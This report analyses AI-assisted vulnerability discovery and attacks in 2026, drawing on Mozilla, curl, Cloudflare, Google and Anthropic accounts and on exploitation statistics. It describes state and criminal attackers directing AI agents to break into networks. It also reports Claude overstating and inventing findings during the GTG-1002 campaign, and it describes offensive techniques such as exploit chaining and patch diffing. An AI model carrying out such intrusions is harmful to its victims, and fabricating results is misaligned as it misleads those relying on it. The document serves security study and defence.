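The 181 Firefox attacks were the successful ones among several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had patched. Schneier on Security instead described the flaws as ones that Mythos Preview itself had found. The attacks ran in a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox.

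Anthropic ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier severity scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, while the newer Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. Neither older model got past the third tier, but Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

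### What Mozilla found

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model, and several described their results. Mozilla published the largest count of flaws. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* rates the model as "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla had not seen a bug that an elite human could not have found, and it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability. It argues that people design programs like Firefox in separate parts so that other people can understand them, which limits how strange a flaw can be. This does not rule out new classes of flaw, because elite humans can find those too, as they did with request smuggling.

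The individual bugs are better evidence. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes twelve, five of them use-after-free flaws. One was 20 years old. Another occurs when a table on a web page has more than 65,535 rows, which overflows the space for a number, much the same mistake as in FFmpeg. A less typical bug let a part of the browser that attackers may control send an image to a more trusted part for processing. Finding it required working out how far each part should trust the other. But misplaced trust is a familiar cause of logic flaws, and all twelve bugs look like new instances of known kinds. Mozilla calls its choice of examples "somewhat arbitrary", so the list may leave out other kinds.

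Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It does not usually build an exploit to test a flaw, but rates it as high if the crash looks like a type that attackers can often exploit. It notes that most such flaws would not be enough on their own to compromise Firefox. Some attacks failed because of earlier fixes. Human researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla locked prototypes by default. Its logs showed the AI agents repeatedly trying the same approach and failing.

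Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla credits both the new model and the developers' months of work on the software that directs the models and tests their findings, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the new model.

### Chains of minor flaws

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects and speeds up websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the model combined bugs that would normally sit in a backlog into one severe exploit. Other leading models found many of the same bugs when Cloudflare ran them through the same system. They explained thoughtfully why a bug mattered but stopped before combining the bugs into an exploit.

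This is close to a fair comparison because only the model changed, but Cloudflare gives no counts and says a like-for-like comparison is difficult. Its example of a typical chain turns a use-after-free into the ability to read and write memory, then uses return-oriented programming. Human attackers use the same steps, so the reported advance is in combining them.

Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly describes a chain that combined two medium-severity flaws and a low-severity one into a critical attack. The company does not identify the flaws, so outsiders can classify the chain as new only by taking its word. It also says that in under three weeks the models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organization's systems with its permission.

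Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the discovery of 75 flaws in Palo Alto Networks' products to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models together. This count is also easy to misread. The company recorded the 75 flaws under 26 CVE numbers, and it usually publishes fewer than five CVE numbers a month, so the comparable figure is 26, which gives a smaller increase than 75 would. The security blog flyingpenguin argues that the company's own database of advisories contradicts its account.

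Mozilla groups its bugs even more heavily, putting 316 internally discovered bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers. Other projects give each flaw its own number, so CVE counts from different organisations can differ widely for the same amount of work.

### One flaw in curl

The team behind curl was the least impressed with Mythos Preview. Curl is a program and library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned its code for the team in May 2026. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl already documents and one was an ordinary bug.

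Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing and saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. As Stenberg points out, these fixes had already removed the easier bugs, which made the remaining ones harder to find. A fair comparison would have tested every tool on the same version of the code.

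The May scan reported no memory flaws in curl, but four have been found since. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. It was a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading data to it, though this requires so many conditions that a crash is much more likely. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, found two more use-after-free flaws and a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice. Unless programmers introduced all four flaws after the May scan, it missed at least one.

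The OSS Scanner then sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in November. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the team judged them.

| Verdict of the curl team | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the team had raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability in between. In November the scanner usually flagged code that did have a fault, but the fault was usually not a security problem. In one case, the scanner's proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

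Curl still provides some of the best evidence on novelty because its flaws are so varied, and a search that covers more than memory corruption is more likely to find an unfamiliar type of flaw. By late November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of them. AI had played some part in every report of the preceding few months. Yet Stenberg wrote in May that no AI had reported a vulnerability "of a novel kind", only new instances of established errors.

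### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, argues that Anthropic's results depend less on the model than people assume. In an experiment described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE gave much smaller models the code around several of Anthropic's published flaws. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including a cheap one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (learned numbers) at a time. Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

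Detecting a flaw in code that somebody has already selected is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. The person who chooses the excerpt has done part of the search, and the model's false alarms hardly matter. If a model wrongly flagged 5 percent of the functions it read, it would produce 5,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 functions, and somebody would have to pick out the real flaw from them. Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any.

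AISLE accepted the challenge and built an open-source scanner called nano-analyzer to run small models over whole codebases. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests and that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed new bugs it found. The new bugs are stronger evidence because the old flaw was already public.

In a less conclusive outside test, described in *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner with two freely available models on about 50 files from the relevant part of FreeBSD. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made this less clear. Scanning 50 files is a more realistic test than scanning a single excerpt, but still covers only a small part of an operating system.

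Fort, who works for AISLE, later compared the two companies' public records in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Each company had three CVE numbers for FreeBSD in the same release cycle. Fort admits that both may have findings they have not disclosed. The tally also leaves out how much each search cost and how serious the flaws were.

AISLE has made a reasonable case that smaller models can find many of these flaws if the surrounding system is good, but it has not shown that the models can exploit them. Anthropic's strongest claims are about turning flaws into working attacks, the step at which Cloudflare saw other models stop. If small models can recognise the flaws so easily, it is strange that the flaws lasted for decades. One participant in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* was more surprised that human researchers had missed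 them than that an AI model had found them.

### A beginner finds a critical flaw

People no longer need to be security researchers to find some of these flaws. In November 2026, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, who had no coding experience, used AI to find a critical flaw of a known kind in a plugin for WordPress, the website software, in six hours. Anthropic had described a similar case in April. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find ways to take over a program remotely, and the next morning they had a complete, working exploit.

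One success is too little evidence to estimate how often a beginner would succeed, and plugins vary greatly in quality. But a few years earlier, the reporter would have had to learn to program first. The plugin flaw is only a new instance, the lowest of the four grades, because the grades measure how original an attack is, not how much skill its finder needed.

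## What attackers have done with AI

Mozilla and the curl team look for flaws so they can fix them. Criminals and spies keep their work secret, so most of what outsiders know about their use of AI comes from companies that sell AI models or investigate break-ins.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

Anthropic reported the first well-documented case in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

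People chose the targets and built a framework that divided each intrusion into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The model looked for ways in, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, it found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. It wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked, and reported to a human operator, who approved the next step.

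Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Anthropic did not explain how it counted the work, and the tasks differ greatly in importance. Choosing a target might take a person ten minutes, while scanning its network takes an agent hours, but any competent attacker could already automate the scan.

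The framework relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that professional testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and its custom code mostly connected these programs to the model. All the steps that Anthropic describes fit existing ATT&CK entries. The request forgery flaw is at most a new instance of a well-known class. The campaign was new in how few people it needed and how fast it ran.

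Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the operators down. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A real network, unlike the benchmarks, has no verifier to confirm whether a document is valuable. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so this campaign is a poor guide to how often a current model would make such errors.

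Outsiders could not check much of this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would help other companies look for the same group. Several security researchers criticised it for that. Anthropic also corrected a claim about speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

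### A flaw in a login check

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent cybercriminals who had teamed up to use the exploit in a mass attack. It got past two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. Google reported no victims.

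The flaw came from a trust assumption that the developer had written into the program as a fixed rule. Google did not identify the product or the rule. Such a rule might, for example, skip the second factor for any request with a certain label, and an outsider could copy that label.

An attacker would still need a valid username and password, so the flaw is less dangerous than one that lets anybody in. But stolen passwords are common, and two-factor authentication is meant to stop people who use them. An administration tool can also give whoever logs in a great deal of control.

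Google argues that language models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. Fuzzers detect crashes, and this program never crashed. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, mostly look for places where user input reaches a dangerous operation, and this flaw did not involve one. A model can read the code that demands a second factor, infer that the developer meant it to apply to everyone, and notice that a fixed exception contradicts this. Google adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies, where the developer's intent is much harder to determine.

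This flaw was also easier to verify than most logic flaws, because an agent with a test account could try to log in without the second factor.

The evidence of AI involvement comes from the exploit's code, which had many explanatory comments like those in teaching materials, detailed help menus and a tidy textbook layout. The code also gave the flaw an invented score on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for severity. A criminal has little reason to make up such a score, so this is good evidence that a model wrote the script. Google said it had high confidence that a model had also helped to find the flaw, though it did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

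The published evidence for that second claim is weaker. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code, which would contain the same comments and invented score. The flaw is a case of misplaced trust, which is consistent with a model having found it, but human researchers find such flaws too. Google may have had evidence it did not publish.

Either way, the flaw is a new example of an old problem, in which programmers make exceptions to login checks and attackers find them.

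### Old cases and a new kind of malware

Other attackers in the May report used AI to make better use of old knowledge. Some experimented with a plugin that gives a model a digest of more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases collected by the Chinese bug bounty platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the examples help the model analyze code as an experienced specialist would and find logic flaws it might otherwise miss. Any previously unknown flaw it finds this way will probably resemble one reported a decade ago.

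APT45, a North Korean group, sent an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google considers the resulting collection of exploits too large to manage without AI. But each exploit would be no more original than those other people had already written for the same flaw.

PROMPTSPY, Android malware first identified by the security company ESET, is more plausibly a new technique. It sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini, receives instructions on where to tap, and performs the tap. Older malware usually relies on actions written in advance, which can fail on phones with a different layout. PROMPTSPY's operators can instead supply a goal and use the model to generate the steps.

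PROMPTSPY is new because it puts an AI agent that operates the phone inside malware. Malware that taps the screen is old, and software companies had already built legitimate agents that operate phones and computers this way. Using an agent could let the malware work on many phones and make an unreliable kind of automation more dependable, much as Kettle's timing test did for request smuggling. Google disabled the attackers' accounts and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store. It did not say how many phones the program had infected.

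### Thousands of passwords in under six hours

Google's September 2026 report described an attack that relied almost entirely on speed. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of the year. A criminal took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure (computing capacity rented from a provider) and ran a group of AI agents on it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker needed only a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details. It took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other parties.

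The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they arose. The written instructions served as playbooks, so somebody had already worked out how such a campaign should run. The six-hour figure probably excludes the time spent writing the instructions. A fair comparison with a human team would count preparation on both sides.

Neither account mentions a new flaw or a new way of stealing passwords. The campaign was new because one attacker could do in an afternoon what Google associates with larger and better-funded groups. That speed matters to defenders because a company that takes a day to investigate an alert won't respond until after a six-hour campaign has ended.

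Matthews reports that criminals have also broken into companies' cloud accounts and run AI systems at the victims' expense. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total. Heelan expected attackers' token budgets to limit how many exploits they produce, but attackers who steal computing power can make many failed attempts without paying for them.

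### From a patch to a break-in

The September report also said that Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that this changed two months later. The November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described exploit_agent, the n-day tool on the exposed server.

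The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, an old method called patch diffing. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports* notes that this method has traditionally required a skilled researcher. The system also wrote exploits and ran them automatically. It could use several language models, some from AI companies and some running on the operator's own equipment.

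In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said the case was the first Google had identified in which attackers used language models to automate all three stages: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. In the May case, AI had helped with only the first two stages, and the criminals were still planning the attack.

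#### Which flaws it used

Because exploit_agent started from published patches, it was looking for n-days. Riley reports Google's explanation that a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to study, so attackers may find it more efficient to use models on patched flaws than to search for zero-days.

The public record does not identify the flaws exploited by the AI framework that Google found. Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response* found no CVE numbers, dates or victim counts to cite. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, describes an excerpt in which the framework examines the access controls of Spectra, a WordPress plugin. This does not prove that the framework broke into a site using the plugin.

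Some of the flaws may not have been n-days. Agents in ExploitGym often came across a second, more useful flaw near the one they were supposed to use, and an agent reading the code around a patch could do the same. But none of the accounts mentions such a discovery, so "n-days" is the best description of what Google found.

#### What succeeded

The server held stolen data, so its operator had broken into at least one system. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Riley reports that the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, for installing web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a hacked web server remotely), and for removing web shells left by rival attackers. Some of the stolen data may therefore have come from guessed passwords rather than from exploits the AI had written.

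Vanderlee's description implies that the automated exploits got into at least some organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age more cautiously that the system could go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step. Google published no success rate that could show whether the exploits worked.

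Exploit_agent automated the work of turning a patch into an attack. Nothing published about it points to a new flaw, exploit chain or class of flaw. Researchers at Anthropic tested a similar setup by giving models Windows kernel code from before and after a patch, but a criminal assembled Exploit_agent and used it against other people's websites.

### PaperCut before and after disclosure

The case of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software, shows that a new attack can do much of its damage after it first appears. In late August 2026, attackers chained two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut's servers, which Faisal describes as a way around the login check and an unsafe method of loading code. Together they let an outsider run code on a server without a password. In this report's terms, the attack was a new chain of two new instances.

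The flaws then became public. Within a day, outside researchers and the security company Huntress had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, an attack campaign reached hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors malicious internet traffic, believes these attackers also used language models to build their exploits. In one case, within minutes of gaining a foothold, they had domain administrator rights, which give control over a whole Windows network.

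By then the chain was no longer new. Neither Riley nor Information Age attributes the original August discovery to AI. AI's documented role was to reproduce the attack, test known flaws and compile lists of targets, which was enough to affect hundreds of organisations.

AI may have played a larger part in a similar WordPress case. In July, *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI had helped to find and weaponise wp2shell, an attack that chains two flaws. Patches existed by the time of the mass attacks, but millions of sites may have been exposed. The chain may have been new, but the criminals who used it on unpatched sites were reusing it.

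A smaller operation used AI to help build an attack chain called PHP2Shell. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker gained full control of 25 servers and targeted Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on many Windows networks, in a US government environment.

### One operator and 650,000 systems

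Most threat reports describe attackers' successes and leave out their failures, but logs on a server belonging to a group called UAT-10147 recorded both. Security researchers at Cisco Talos examined all 6,360 files on the server and published their findings in December 2026. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* summarises those findings. More than 200 of the files showed strong signs of AI assistance, and the logs covered scans of more than 650,000 systems, mostly in the Asia-Pacific region.

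The confirmed break-ins used flaws in the server software cPanel, CyberPanel and PHP for which patches already existed. The attacker tried to exploit a 2024 flaw on 13,028 CyberPanel machines and ran commands on 24 of them, or about 0.18 percent. The attacker also exploited another 2024 flaw on 18 Windows servers running PHP.

Even a perfect exploit fails on a patched machine, and many of the 13,028 were probably patched, so the low rate doesn't measure how well AI writes exploits. It does show why scale can matter more than originality to such an attacker. When each attempt costs almost nothing, getting into 24 servers may be worthwhile even with 13,000 failures.

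Another operator ran attacks at a pace that one person would struggle to match by hand. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, from the security vendor VULONE, describes 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days, or about four a day, against governments and companies in Asia. The operations reached 48 systems, but "reached" could mean anything from a brief connection to full control, so the number is hard to compare with other cases.

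Many of these attackers used existing agents instead of building their own. Google found one attacker using CAIRN, an open-source framework for penetration testing, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another used a modified version of a similar system, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia between late August and early October. According to the May report, a suspected Chinese attacker had used two other frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. These tools automate the work of professional testers, so they tend to use methods those testers already use.

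### What investigators cannot see

Each company sees only the attacks that touch its own products or customers. Anthropic could study GTG-1002 because the group used Claude. Google's September report drew on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, and on Google's tracking of known groups and activity on its own platforms. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with an AI company. Exploit_agent could use privately run models, and ITPro reports that UNC6508, a China-linked group that attacked US medical facilities, hosted a model in cloud systems it had broken into.

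Several of the most detailed cases are also known in such detail because the attackers were careless. The operators of exploit_agent, UAT-10147's tools and the 66 operations in Asia all left a server exposed to the internet, so investigators could read the attackers' files instead of reconstructing events from the victims' side. Attackers who avoid this mistake may also be more skilled, so a collection of cases built from exposed servers will probably contain too many simple attacks and too few original ones.

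Attackers can easily remove evidence that they used AI. Deleting the comments and the invented severity score from a script would remove much of the evidence Google cited in May. A skilled developer might rewrite the code anyway to make it more reliable. An original exploit that looks like a human expert's work could therefore have come from a model, and investigators would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

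Analysts can also overstate AI's role. A script may show a model's style only because a criminal asked the model to tidy up existing code, but the attack will still be reported as AI-assisted. John Hultquist of Google says that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity." That assumption is sensible for planning defences, but it can't be used to work out how many attacks would have failed without a model.

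The companies that publish these reports also sell AI models, security services or both. Anthropic had reasons both to play down the misuse of its product and to advertise the product's capabilities, and Google sells defences against the attacks it describes. Their reports are more reliable on specific findings, such as a file on a server, than on broad claims about a new era.

Autonomous tools are still fairly easy to notice because they act quickly and leave many traces. Google expects them to become harder to detect as they improve. If Google is right, a drop in reported cases could mean either that attackers have stopped using these tools or that they have learned to use them well.

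## Statistics on disclosure and exploitation

The known cases of AI-assisted attacks come largely from attackers who made mistakes. Statistics cover far more flaws but give little detail about any single attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts the vulnerabilities disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026 and how many of them attackers exploited. It also compares the flaws that AI found with the rest.

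### The growth in disclosures

The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Carrier Management (2026) reports a similar rise in the US National Vulnerability Database, which had recorded 45,207 flaws by late July, close to the total for all of 2025. Carrier Management attributes the growth to AI.

AI is not the only cause of the growth in CVE records. Some open-source projects now assign CVE numbers automatically, which can inflate the total. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 5,000 of the CVE records from January to August mention the Linux kernel, and that Google did not see attackers use any of those flaws as a zero-day. Many of the year's disclosures also came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026). The growth also began well before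 AI models were good at finding flaws, since yearly submissions to the US database rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025.

According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerability reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, quadrupled in early 2026 compared with the previous 90 days. The number of people sending them more than doubled, so the average person sent less than twice as many as before. Some of the newcomers may have started only because AI made it possible, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better tools from that of more people searching.

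Epoch AI had the same difficulty with a narrower count. It looked at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software, and counted only high-severity and critical vulnerabilities. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic released the model to them, and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI expected both figures to grow, because new flaws take time to appear in public records.

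The timing suggests that the model was responsible for the increase, but spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic's programme for these organisations included up to $100 million in usage credits for its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Suppose a company used to spend $10,000 a month on AI searches and found ten serious flaws. If it now spends $40,000 and finds 36, it finds 260 percent more flaws but spends slightly more on each one. A cheaper, older model might have done just as well with the larger budget.

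Settling the question would require running old and new models on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI's count lacks this comparison because all 21 organisations had access to the new model. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Both save time for the people who check the findings, so they could increase the number of confirmed flaws even if the model detected no more of them.

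### What kinds of flaws AI finds

CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered, so Google compares the flaws it considers likely AI discoveries with all others. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) notes that this method undercounts AI's contribution, partly because cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

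Missing labels can also distort the comparison. Some AI discoveries are probably in the second group because they were reported without a label, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. But companies may be more eager to credit AI with an impressive discovery than with a trivial one, which would exaggerate the difference.

The table combines figures from Antipov and from Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The risk ratings are Google's own and differ from CVSS scores.

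| | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

Remote code execution means that an attacker can run code of their choice on somebody else's machine over a network. It can result from many different mistakes, such as copying an overlong user name into memory or passing a website visitor's text to the operating system as a command. The share of flaws that allow it can therefore double without anyone finding a new class of flaw. Antipov reports that AI agents more often find memory corruption and logic errors that traditional code-scanning tools miss. Researchers have known about both kinds of error for decades.

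There is almost no gap at the top of the scale, where 4 percent of the AI discoveries are rated high-risk, compared with 3 percent of the others. Google reserves that rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, and often widely, without overcoming a major obstacle. Many of the AI discoveries that allow remote code execution must therefore fail to meet these criteria, perhaps because they work only in an unusual configuration.

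Google thinks the difference between the groups is largely due to which code researchers point their agents at. Researchers tend to choose critical components, such as widely used C and C++ libraries and hypervisors (programs that run several virtual computers on one machine). A human expert who examined only that code would also find more serious flaws than one who tested small website plugins. A fairer comparison would use flaws that people and AI found in the same programs.

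Feedback also affects which flaws AI agents find. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, attributes the surge of AI discoveries in browsers and operating systems to crashes, which give clear proof of a flaw. The statistics therefore partly reflect which flaws are easy to confirm.

Software that itself uses AI is a likely place to find any new classes of vulnerability. Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in such software over the whole period, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. About half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for coordinating AI agents. Attackers can sometimes make these frameworks run code through prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it was only supposed to read it. Prompt injection is much newer than the buffer overflow, but people had already described it. Its consequences here, such as running commands and bypassing access checks,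 are also familiar. Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful of these flaws.

The figures show a shift among known kinds of flaws and no sign of a new class. They might not reveal a new class, though, because someone recording an unfamiliar flaw may choose the closest existing type, and a few such cases would go unnoticed among 10,000 disclosures a month.

### How many flaws attackers use

Google saw attackers exploit 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, or about one in 431. That is already more than the 127 exploited in all of 2025. The n-day row below is approximate because it is the monthly total minus the zero-days.

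| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month | 2.5 | 7 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities with a high-risk rating | 28 | 75 |

Exploited n-days nearly tripled, which supports Google's view that they account for most of the growth. But zero-days make up about three of the roughly seven additional exploited flaws each month. August had 22 zero-days, and without it the 2026 monthly average would have been between nine and ten. One more month of data could make the rise in zero-days look either trivial or important.

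Google's researchers say only that AI may have made n-days the easier option for attackers. News headlines made stronger claims, including one that described AI as "fuelling" exploitation. Google's explanation is plausible because Exploit_agent relied on n-days, but these statistics do not count how many of the 141 exploits AI helped to write.

The proportion of flaws that attackers exploit has barely changed. If the US database recorded slightly more than 45,000 flaws in 2025, the 127 exploited ones were just under 0.3 percent of the total, compared with 0.23 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure will probably rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

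VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3 percent) by the middle of 2026, roughly the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's data. VulnCheck's rates are higher than Google's partly because it lists many more exploited vulnerabilities, nearly 500 in six months, so the two companies' rates are not comparable.

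In Google's figures, vulnerabilities discovered by AI allow remote code execution about twice as often as others, which could make them more attractive to attackers. VulnCheck did not find that attackers prefer them, although 14 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Patrick Garrity, who carried out the analysis, believes that AI is currently helping defenders strengthen software more than it is helping attackers find flaws first. Garrity also counted more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported through its programme for selected organisations. Only 126 had become published CVE records, of which attackers had used one, so statistics based on CVE numbers left out most of the findings.

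Attackers can benefit from a flaw that a defender's AI found. In early 2026, an agent from Hacktron AI discovered CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote access software. The flaw let an outsider run operating-system commands without logging in. BeyondTrust released a patch in early February. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven. They stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency. Google calls such cases an early indicator and does not yet see an established trend. The flaw was a command injection, a very old class, and the groups used it because it gave them a way into companies' networks.

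### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the number of days between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first use by attackers. It is negative if the attack came first. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets the 2025 estimate to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is available.

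This does not necessarily mean that attackers usually have a week's head start, as a made-up set of ten flaws shows.

| Flaw | First attack, in days after the patch |
|---|---|
| A | −90 |
| B | −30 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 10 |
| E | 25 |
| F | 40 |
| G, H, I and J | Never |

Only the six exploited flaws have a time to exploit. Their times add up to −42 days, so the mean is

−42 ÷ 6 = −7

But attackers exploited only two of the ten flaws before the patch, four after it, and four not at all. The median of the six exploitation times, halfway between the third and fourth, is 6.5 days after the patch. No flaw in the set was exploited a week before its patch. In reality, far more of the flaws would never be exploited, since Google saw attacks on only about one in 431 disclosed flaws.

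The mean also depends on what investigators discover. If they learned that the attackers using flaw A had started 30 days earlier than anyone thought, the mean would fall from −7 to −12, although no attacker had become faster. The mean would also fall if a software maker took longer to release a patch.

By contrast, the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. In the same period, 23 percent of the exploited flaws had been attacked on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent. The mean can therefore be minus seven days even when attackers first use most flaws weeks or months after publication. The two companies also count from different events and study different sets of flaws.

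Mandiant's figure is weak evidence about AI. Mandiant (2026) based its metrics on investigations of attacks from 2025, which predate the models that did so well in the 2026 exploit-writing tests. Most of the drop since 2018 (64 of 70 days) had happened by 2024. Attackers used AI in 2025, as the GTG-1002 campaign showed, but the average does not separate AI-assisted attacks from others.

There is also a limit to how far faster patch analysis could lower the average. If AI let attackers exploit flaws C to F on the day of the patch, the mean would fall to −20. Without zero-days such as flaws A and B, however, it could never go below zero, however quickly attackers worked. The clearest use of AI so far has been to exploit n-days.

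VulnCheck's median is more relevant because it includes the first half of 2026. If AI were helping attackers turn patches into exploits, the median should fall, and it did, from 120 to 80 days. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, so the fastest attacks did not become more common even as disclosures rose sharply. Other changes, such as better detection, could also explain part of the drop.

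### Leaks and rumours

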